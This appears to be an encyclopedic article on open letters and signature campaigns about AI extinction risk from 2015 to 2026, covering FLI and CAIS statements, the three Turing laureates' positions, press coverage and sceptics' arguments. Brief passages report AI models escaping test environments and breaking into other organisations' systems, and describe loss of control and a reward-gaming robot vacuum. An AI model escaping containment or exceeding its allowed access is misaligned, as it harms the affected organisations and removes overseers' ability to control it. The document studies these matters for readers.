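# Scientists' signatures and Turing laureates in the case that AI could cause human extinction

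## The dismissal the letters were meant to answer

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence leads to the death of all humans. Most versions of the worry concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. In the usual account, a misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and by the time anyone notices, people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Some accounts add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors and each generation builds the next one faster. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list extinction among the dangers of superintelligence, alongside geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors.

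Around 2014, much of the press and many AI researchers treated the idea that AI could cause human extinction as science fiction that no serious researcher believed. Since 2015, people who take the idea seriously have tried to show that respected people agree with them, mainly through open letters, which are public texts that people sign. When the text is a single sentence, organisers tend to call it a statement. The organisers have sought signatures from eminent scientists in particular to counter the earlier dismissal.

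In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek anticipated this reply in an op-ed in the British newspaper *The Independent*. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014) ran under Hawking's name and took its title from a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. The four wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but that doing so might be the worst mistake in history. They argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does, that a machine that clever could repeatedly improve its own design, and that its long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They also complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was working on the problem. A sceptic could still have objected that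 only one of the four writers worked on AI.

The other prominent warnings had the same weakness. The most detailed came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed for an academic journal. The loudest came from Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Then in December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) reported the reaction for the news agency AFP. It opened with HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the humanoids of *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*, and then quoted experts. Only Bostrom and an anthropologist sided with Hawking. The AI researchers were much more skeptical. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia in Paris called the warning "over the top", Mathieu Lafourcade in Montpellier found it "a little apocalyptic",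 and Tony Cohn in Leeds did not expect full AI in his lifetime.

Both people spreading the alarm and people mocking it used film imagery. When the first big open letter came out in January 2015, IFLScience presented it as a plan to "prevent the creation of terminators". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was a furious response to such coverage. It complained that reporters kept quoting Musk and Hawking, though neither specialized in the subject, and said that AI researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority". Another article in the magazine, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, traced the two men's assumptions to science fiction. Sherman (2015) began *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* with 1950s B movies, under a photograph from a robot demonstration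 at MIT.

The dismissal included real arguments as well as mockery. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, had pointed out that people had been predicting AI within 15 to 25 years ever since the field began in 1956, and that none of the predictions had come true. Allan Tucker of Brunel University thought that machines lacked the drive to survive that humans got from evolution, and that engineers would find it very hard to give them one. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Popular Science that extra computing power does not produce explosive gains, because the difficulty of many problems grows exponentially too. He doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians.

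Selman's doubt is harder to defend now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the company's code. About a month later, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced advances on ten major open mathematical problems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Ganascia's objection has held up better. He said that Hawking had no data to show that technology would start developing on its own, apart from humans, and a machine's skill at mathematics doesn't settle that point either way.

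### The organisers and the three laureates

Two American non-profits organised the best-known letters. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its purpose is to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies. Its founders include Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who co-created Skype and invested early in the AI company DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). FLI was one of the four institutes that the 2014 op-ed had singled out for doing serious work.

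FLI's first letter, in January 2015, was broad enough for people with quite different worries to sign it, and it was not simply an answer to the dismissal of AI risk as science fiction. Selman, who contributed to the letter, said its purpose was to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, another FLI founder, wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people, and the attention to superintelligence alarmed her. Yet within days Musk had committed $10 million to safety research, with FLI handing out the grants, and Popular Science added a note conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

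The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research, field-building and advocacy organisation whose executive director is the researcher Dan Hendrycks, organised the *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The one-sentence statement put extinction risk from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, CAIS explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who worries privately but assumes that colleagues would laugh has a reason to keep quiet until they see that those colleagues have signed.

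The three most important names in this history are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks, the technique underlying today's AI systems. Journalists often call them the "godfathers of AI". Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who also used to work at Google, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, is the most cited AI scientist in the world, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and chairs the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). LeCun headed Facebook's AI laboratory when FLI published its first letter.

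Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed that letter, as the list of names under the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) confirms. Signing it committed them to little more than the view that safety research was worthwhile. By July 2023, two of the three godfathers, Hinton and Bengio, had come to see AI as a potential source of humanity's downfall, but LeCun had not (Fortune, 2023). Hinton and Bengio signed another letter in October 2026, after AI models had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. LeCun did not sign it. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports his view that those incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk.

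The complaint of 2014, that the people warning about AI did not work on it, no longer applies. Another example of the change, from lower down the 2015 list, is Paul Christiano, who signed as a graduate student at Berkeley. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and "in the very near term".

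### The principal letters

The requests have become more specific over time. Signatories asked for research in 2015, for a pause and for the risk to be made a global priority in 2023, and for a conditional ban on superintelligence in 2025. The 2026 letters are mostly about oversight mechanisms, and much of the push for them came from that summer's security breaches. In the first breach, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

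Later that July, employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) lists two non-profits as supporters, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. In September a coalition of groups that test AI systems called for outside evaluators in every frontier company. One signatory, the former Anthropic team lead David Duvenaud, told Vennavally-Rao (2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*) that companies should not be "grading their own homework". David Lie of the University of Toronto, who helped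 draft the October letter, told Nichols (2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*) that it came out of conversations between AI and security researchers.

| Date | Organiser | Request | Signatories at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | FLI | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | over 70 | CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) |
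| March 2023 | FLI | A six-month pause on developing powerful AI | 1,100 | Fortune |
| May 2023 | CAIS | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority | hundreds | Center for AI Safety |
| October 2025 | FLI | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | over 700 | Free Malaysia Today |
| July 2026 | AI company employees, with two non-profits | US support for tools to pace AI development | over 1,100 | Allwork.Space |
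| September 2026 | AI Evaluator Forum | Independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company | over 100 | Vennavally-Rao |
| October 2026 | AI and security researchers | An international body for containment standards and incident reports | about 400 | Reuters |

Only the CAIS statement is entirely about extinction. The October 2026 letter is about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, so someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still sign it.

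The signature counts that organisers quote later are also much higher than those at release. The 2015 letter began with some 70 AI scientists and safety researchers and now has 11,251 signatures. The superintelligence statement grew from about 700 signatures to 134,015, which makes it more like a petition than a gathering of experts.

Many other public statements have appeared alongside these. In September 2024 a group of scientists warned that loss of human control over AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity (Fortune, 2024). Unions, religious groups and campaigners endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March 2026. In July more than 200 experts, including Nobel laureates, wrote about jobs and the economy (Reuters, *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*, 2026). People who reject tight controls on AI also collect signatures. Four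 days before "Pacing the Frontier", Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was rallying large technology companies behind a letter in favour of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

### What people dispute

Supporters and critics agree on most of the facts above. They first disagree about what a list of names can show. A handful of serious researchers who worry about extinction is enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher does. It is much harder to establish from a list whether the danger is real, but people who cite the letters often go from the first conclusion to the second.

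Critics call citing eminent scientists an appeal to authority, meaning an argument that a claim is true because a respected person holds it. That can be good reasoning when the person is competent in the subject, independent, and in agreement with peers. Hawking's competence in AI was open to challenge in 2014. Hinton's and Bengio's is much harder to fault, but LeCun also has a Turing Award and disagrees with them, so anyone who counts Turing Awards has to count his as well.

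Critics now suspect the motives of the people warning about AI, because many of them sell it. The 2014 complaint was nearly the reverse, that the people warning were too far from the technology. TIME pointed out in 2023 that many of the CAIS statement's top signatories held powerful posts at AI labs and at the technology companies that fund them. Some critics see the warnings as advertising, since saying a product might end the world makes it sound impressive. Others see regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Neither charge applies easily to a retired professor, and people read the list so differently largely because it mixes professors with chief executives.

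People also disagree about whether the letters change anything. A month before the October 2026 letter, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety with no formal means of enforcement, an arrangement the letter's 400 signatories called inadequate. Film robots also still appear in coverage of the issue. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026), which reported on Nobel laureates' July 2026 call for global safeguards on AI, began with HAL 9000.

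## How the signatures were gathered, 2015 to 2023

The Future of Life Institute held its first meeting on 15 March 2014, at the home of Max Tegmark and his wife and co-founder, Meia Chita-Tegmark. About thirty students, professors and other thinkers from around Boston attended and agreed that the first big goal should be to make AI-safety research mainstream. Tegmark (2017) writes in *Life 3.0* that the founders thought mainstream AI researchers often dismissed talk of risk as Luddite scaremongering, and that many of those who did worry kept quiet because they didn't want to look like alarmist technophobes.

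Frank Wilczek suggested starting with an op-ed, which became the 2014 article under Hawking's name. Tegmark asked Stuart Russell, whom he had never met, to be a co-author. The New York Times and many other American papers turned the piece down, so Tegmark put it on his Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the front page, and Tegmark credits it with a wave of press coverage that lasted the rest of the year. But to change minds among AI researchers, the founders needed other AI researchers to speak up.

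### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI next had to get the world's leading AI researchers into one place. Tegmark expected this to be difficult, since the topic was controversial and the hosts were outsiders whom most of the guests didn't know. So FLI tried to make the invitation as easy to accept as possible. It banned the media, picked a beach resort in Puerto Rico in January, and charged nothing, because Jaan Tallinn was paying. The founders also chose the least alarmist title they could, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". They had named the institute in the same spirit, after Chita-Tegmark insisted on something as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute".

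Tegmark says the most important move was teaming up with Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook. Russell's involvement allowed the founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to build an organising committee from inside the field. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the committee's eleven members, including all three founders of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig of Google. Tegmark was the only FLI founder on it. Researchers who would have ignored a physicist and the co-creator of Skype had much more reason to answer the committee.

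The guests stayed from 2 to 5 January 2015 and met under Chatham House rules, so nobody could share what a speaker had said without permission. According to Popular Science, the organisers would not give reporters a complete guest list even afterwards. The programme's four themes were the economy, how and when human-level AI might arrive, law and ethics, and an intelligence explosion, which is recursive self-improvement that runs fast enough to leave humans far behind. Speakers in the session on the last theme, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", included Nick Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the sceptical Bart Selman. One of the panelists was Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist better known for writing science fiction.

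Tegmark's slogan for the weekend was "from worrying to working", meaning that people should stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could start right away. This made recruitment much easier, because the guests disagreed widely about the danger. When the organisers asked the AI researchers by what year human-level AI was as likely as not to exist, the median answer was 2055, and some guessed hundreds of years or more. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, passionately defended the view that digital minds are the natural and desirable next step in evolution. All of these people could still support some safety research. Tegmark compares it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if your house will probably never burn down.

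Musk promised money for that research on 4 January, a week before the letter became public, so his later $10 million announcement was part of the same campaign.

### The 2015 letter and its first names

The open letter that came out of the conference is very mild, and neither extinction nor superintelligence appears in it. Its signatories recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The strongest warning in the letter is about "potential pitfalls", and it comes right after a sentence on the prospect of eradicating disease and poverty.

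Most of the substance was in an attached Future of Life Institute research agenda by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. The agenda divides near-term work on robust AI into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means ensuring that the specification doesn't lead to unwanted behaviour. Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means that people can still correct it once it is running. The example for validity is a robot vacuum cleaner that is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps out its dirt container and cleans up the same dirt. This is a harmless version of the failure that people fear from superintelligence, and engineers who dismiss that fear can still recognize the bug.

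The agenda discusses AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive tasks in a separate section on long-term priorities. It claims only that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such AI negligible, and it repeats the home-insurance comparison. It also notes that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

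The order of the names on the Future of Life Institute's list shows how much the committee mattered. Russell comes first, followed by Tom Dietterich, who was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), then Horvitz, Selman, Francesca Rossi and the three DeepMind founders. Dietterich had attended the conference, and the other seven had organised it. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth.

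It is less clear how FLI got those three to sign. None of them is in the conference's group photograph, though Horvitz and Norvig are missing from it too. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, listed the prominent signatories when it announced the letter on 11 January but didn't mention any of the three, so they may have signed a little later. The editor of *AI Magazine*, which printed the letter that winter, wrote that the earliest names appeared in the order in which people signed. That is hard to reconcile with a list that puts most of FLI's founders near the end. Someone probably arranged the list to open with people whom other AI researchers would respect.

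AAAI, the field's professional body, publishes *AI Magazine*, so it was now circulating the letter. By then nearly 7,000 people had signed. The count had passed 8,000 when Tegmark wrote his book, and it later passed 11,000. These totals are poor evidence of what AI researchers thought, because anyone could sign. The magazine's editor noted that the signatories included self-described filmmakers, artists and health-care professionals. Jensen Huang of Nvidia is also listed as a signatory; he campaigned for open models eleven years later.

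### How the press read the 2015 letter

FLI announced the letter on 11 January with a post by Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Reporters focused on Musk and Hawking, who are 37th and 46th on FLI's list. IT Pro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* named Musk in the second line and mentioned Hawking's warning from the month before. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* also opened with the two men, but added that the signatories weren't calling for a ban.

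Popular Science complained that the BBC and CNET had covered the letter without quoting anyone who worked on it. Tegmark was also annoyed by the coverage. In an essay for Edge, a website where scientists answer big questions, he invited people to read the letter and wonder how, within a day, the media could call it "apocalyptic" and "warning of a robot uprising". He thought many journalists couldn't write about AI without a picture of a robot with a gun.

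FLI deserves some of the blame for this, though. It had put Hawking and Musk on its scientific advisory board, and their fame was an obvious reason to want them. Once it had recruited the world's most famous physicist to support a letter about software verification, reporters were going to write about him. FLI's announcement listed thirteen outlets under "sample media coverage", including the BBC and CNET. Some supporters didn't mind the attention. *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, welcomed the start of "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream".

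### Autonomous weapons and the Asilomar principles

FLI's next letter was about weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, announced it in July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and, separately, more than 11,000 from other people. Separate counts are more useful than a single total because readers can see how many signatories work in the field. He also reported that 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations had signed.

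In January 2017 FLI held a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar in California. Bengio and LeCun both came this time, as did Dario Amodei, the future head of Anthropic, and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. Ng had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The participants produced 23 principles for AI, which SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* sorts into research issues, ethical values and longer-term issues. As in 2015, the organisers wanted wording that nearly everyone in the field could accept, and with both Ng and Bostrom taking part, that limited how alarming the principles could be.

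### The pause letter

FLI changed its approach in March 2023. Its new letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The signatories described "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds" and asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. They closed by hoping that everyone could "enjoy a long AI summer" with existing systems.

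A pause would have required a sacrifice from the leading companies, which nothing in the 2015 letter did, and this changed who signed. *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the leading names as Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang, plus the heads of two smaller AI companies. Bengio and Russell are as qualified as anyone, but the others made it easy to see the letter as a celebrity petition, and Musk was now near the top of the list. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, noted that the letter had few signatures from the leading labs.

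Hinton and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind did not sign the letter. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, explains that Hinton was holding back from criticising any company while he still worked at Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The letter made the most demanding request of the period, but only one of the three laureates and none of the three best-known company chiefs signed it.

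### Twenty-two words

The statement that Hinton and the company chiefs signed came two months later. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor then at Cambridge, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated it. He had learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012, then went to study under Bengio. He said he was already worried about extinction and hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. For most of his time in the field, he said, the subject was taboo, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

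Krueger (2023) made a similar complaint in *Facing AI extinction*, published in *New Scientist* that April. The White House press secretary had just laughed at a question about AI killing everyone on Earth, and Krueger asked why more experts weren't weighing in.

Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, which organised the signatures, agreed that people were keeping quiet. He told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people would express concern in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Tegmark had given nearly the same account of 2014. All three men were organisers with an interest in believing they had silent allies, and none of them gives a count. Still, the silence can't have been entirely invented, because several hundred researchers and executives signed once they had a text and others to sign it with.

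The whole text, including the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, is 22 words long. Hendrycks said he kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about which risks mattered or what to do about them, and because "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also told *Fortune* that people might object to small details in anything longer.

The sentence leaves out how AI would kill everyone. In an email that Bova reported in *Entrepreneur*, Hendrycks listed several routes: AI-designed bioweapons, global misinformation, and a dependence on AI so deep that people could no longer simply switch it off. A biosecurity expert could sign because of the first and think the last was nonsense. Meyer explained the brevity less charitably, saying that a text without concrete demands suited the companies.

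CAIS first showed the statement to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, who left Google that month so that he could talk freely about the dangers. It then spread from them to the big AI labs, where some employees signed it. Employees who might have worried in March about looking like cranks could now sign a statement that Hinton had already seen.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the statement on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatories. Hinton is first on its page and Bengio second, followed by the chief executives Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic. The page labels each signatory either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei are in the first group, and Altman is in the second with Bill Gates and the musician Grimes. The labels let readers tell the AI scientists from the other signatories, which FLI's long list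 of 2015 doesn't do.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) sorted the important signatories by credential. It listed people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, three Turing Award winners (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman), and the two most cited computer scientists in the world, Hinton and Bengio. It also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. CAIS had confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution after false names had appeared on the pause letter.

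The signatories also include a Stanford professor of infectious diseases and a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who work on the other dangers the statement names, pandemics and nuclear war. Climate experts signed too, although the statement doesn't mention climate change. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported that the signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia.

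### How the press read the extinction statement

In 2015 reporters had focused on Hawking and Musk rather than the AI researchers. They did something similar in 2023, even though the scientists were now famous and at the top of the list. CAIS headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", but the *New York Times* used "Industry Leaders Warn" in its headline, and *Fortune* built its headline around Altman. This choice was easier to defend than the one in 2015, because it was news that people racing to build a technology had signed a sentence about the risk of it causing human extinction.

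The CAIS headline also went too far when it put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war". Signatories had agreed only that both deserve to be global priorities, and could easily think one much more likely than the other.

Few reporters still claimed that only outsiders were worried, but comparisons to science fiction continued. The linguist Emily Bender said that people should worry about the real harms that companies were doing in the name of AI and "not abt Skynet", the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Charlotte Siegmann of the think tank KIRA conceded in The Decoder's *Existential risk* that talk of AI ending humanity "can feel like science fiction" before giving her reasons for taking it seriously. Some readers felt there had already been too many letters, and Goudarzi (2023) introduced this one in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*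 as "yet another warning".

### The same people and a stronger sentence

The 2023 CAIS statement on extinction drew a surprising number of the same signatories as the 2015 research letter. At least nine of the first fourteen names on the letter are also on the statement: Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, Hinton, Bengio and Norvig. LeCun is the most notable name missing from the statement. Selman's signature is the most unexpected, since he had hoped that the 2015 letter would calm people down about an AI takeover.

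The warnings these people were willing to sign had gone from "potential pitfalls" to extinction, partly because AI had improved faster than they expected. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. His old guess is close to the median in the Puerto Rico poll.

The requests did not grow with the danger described. In 2015 the signatories backed a detailed research programme. In March 2023 they called on specific companies to stop a specific activity, and most people at those companies didn't sign. The extinction statement names the worst danger of the three but makes the least specific request, with no research programme, deadline or rule. The organisers got their strongest list of names by leaving these out.

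In 2015 FLI mainly needed respected AI researchers whose signatures would make it safe for their colleagues to discuss the subject. In 2023 CAIS also wanted the heads of AI companies and experts on other catastrophes. Some of the early recruits had become more useful as signatories by then. Ilya Sutskever signed in 2015 as a researcher at Google and in 2023 as chief scientist of OpenAI. Of the three company chiefs near the top of the statement's list of signatories, Hassabis had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference and Amodei had been at Asilomar.

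## The view that the lists only refute "no serious researcher believes this"

The most modest defence of signature lists is only that they refute the claim that no serious AI researcher thinks AI could cause human extinction. One serious researcher who thinks so is enough to refute it, and a list supplies several in case someone disputes whether the first is serious. On this view, the lists don't show how large the danger is, because they would refute the claim even if everyone on them were wrong about AI.

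Many common complaints about lists don't apply to this use of them. Organisers usually approach people they expect to agree and rarely publish how many refused. That would ruin a survey, but Stuart Russell's concern is a counterexample even if a thousand other researchers declined to sign. A signatory does have to know the subject and actually hold the belief in question to count as a counterexample. FLI's 2015 letter was therefore nearly useless for this purpose, because it didn't mention extinction, and Bart Selman and Yann LeCun signed it while thinking an AI takeover very unlikely. The 2023 statement is much better evidence, because its signatories endorsed a sentence containing the word "extinction".

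### What the sceptics said

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote one of the fullest dismissals, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). He called worrying about malevolent AI "pure fear mongering", described the people raising the alarm as "in tech but not AI", listed films in which computers murder people, and told everyone to relax. He argued that deep learning could pick out pictures of cats without any grasp of what a cat is, and that it gave a machine no goals. A Roomba can't tell a person from any other obstacle. A malevolent AI would need to understand the world, handle tools better than people do, and know humans well enough to outwit them, which Brooks thought would most likely take centuries.

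Brooks also cited an analysis of 95 past predictions to show that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, which is hard to reconcile with his own confidence that it is centuries away. He argued against fears of a machine that intends harm, but the people worried about AI mostly expected harm as a side effect of some other goal. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made this correction a month later. It also predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued for starting safety research early because that research might itself take decades.

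In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might face overpopulation there in hundreds of years, but nobody can do anything productive about it now. He allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, so his point was about priorities. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports a one-line version of the comparison that he gave at a conference a year later, which omits most of this. A few paragraphs from Ng's dismissal, the 2015 interviewer mentioned a possible counterexample, Demis Hassabis, who was less relaxed and had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

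That same February, Bloomberg ran the headline "Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So". Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) went further, claiming that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, and that only a science fiction writer or a non-computer-scientist could imagine human-level intelligence suddenly solving itself. One of the researchers the magazine had interviewed was Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the extinction statement.

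Most of these remarks are generalisations, not claims about every researcher. "Researchers don't think so" is like "birds fly", which a penguin doesn't refute. Ng was careful to talk about "most of the people I talk to", and a handful of counterexamples doesn't refute a claim about most researchers. The dismissal was also fairly accurate as a rough claim about numbers. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, conceded on FLI's own website that "few AI researchers were worried about AI safety" at the start of that year. Six years later, Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, was still suggesting ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. But a reader who sees that headline will probably conclude that nobody who knows the subject agrees with Musk, and a list can correct that.

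### Scott Alexander's counter-list

In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander complained in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that the grounds for dismissing AI risk kept changing. Around 2007, he wrote, people told him to come back when anyone believed in it "besides random Internet crackpots". Then Gates, Hawking and Musk said they were concerned, and the reply became that no real experts were. Alexander was arguing against an article by the writer Ramez Naam. In *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, Polhemus (2015) explains that Naam had pointed out the famous worriers' lack of AI expertise and turned instead to four researchers in the field. One of them, Michael Littman of Brown University, called predictions of computers waking up and turning on people "simply not realistic".

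Alexander limited his own list to senior AI and machine learning researchers, either full professors with many highly cited papers or respected scientists at large companies. Each had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence "and/or" a near-term singularity, the point at which machines start designing better machines. He profiled ten living researchers and added Alan Turing and the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good.

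Because of the "and/or", the list includes some poor counterexamples. Hans Moravec expected robots to replace humans and welcomed them as our heirs. Richard Sutton thought conventional humans would inevitably become less important, which isn't the same as fearing extinction. But others clearly qualify. Russell had written of "perhaps even species-ending problems", and David McAllester, a machine-learning professor in Chicago, called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The poor examples don't weaken the argument, since one good case is enough. They would matter a lot if Alexander had been trying to show how many researchers worried.

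Alexander didn't want his list to suggest a field divided into believers and sceptics, because he thought the two camps agreed on most things. In his view, both thought human-level AI was a long way off, opposed bans on research, and wanted a few bright people to start on the problem. Even LeCun, whom Alexander called probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that people should "design precautionary measures" against a very unlikely uprising. Alexander also admitted that he had seen less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers understood the case for a sudden takeoff. People at FLI helped him with the list, and two days after it appeared, Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) recommended it on the institute's site.

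One commenter under the post objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI. Alexander replied that if critics reject AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, "you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but it is an objection to trusting the worried researchers, which assumes that they exist.

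### Etzioni's survey

The following year Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had signed FLI's 2015 letter, tried to settle the matter with a survey. His September 2016 article in MIT Technology Review was headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent the anonymous survey on his behalf that March to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long records of contribution to the field. The survey used Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked only when the fellows thought we would achieve it.

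Eighty of them, or 41%, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni counted anything over 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Adding those who chose never gave him the 92% that BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported.

Russell and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked respondents for a date, not whether they saw a threat. He had then assumed that a danger more than 25 years away is no danger, which would also rule out climate change as a danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI as evidence that experts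 weren't worried.

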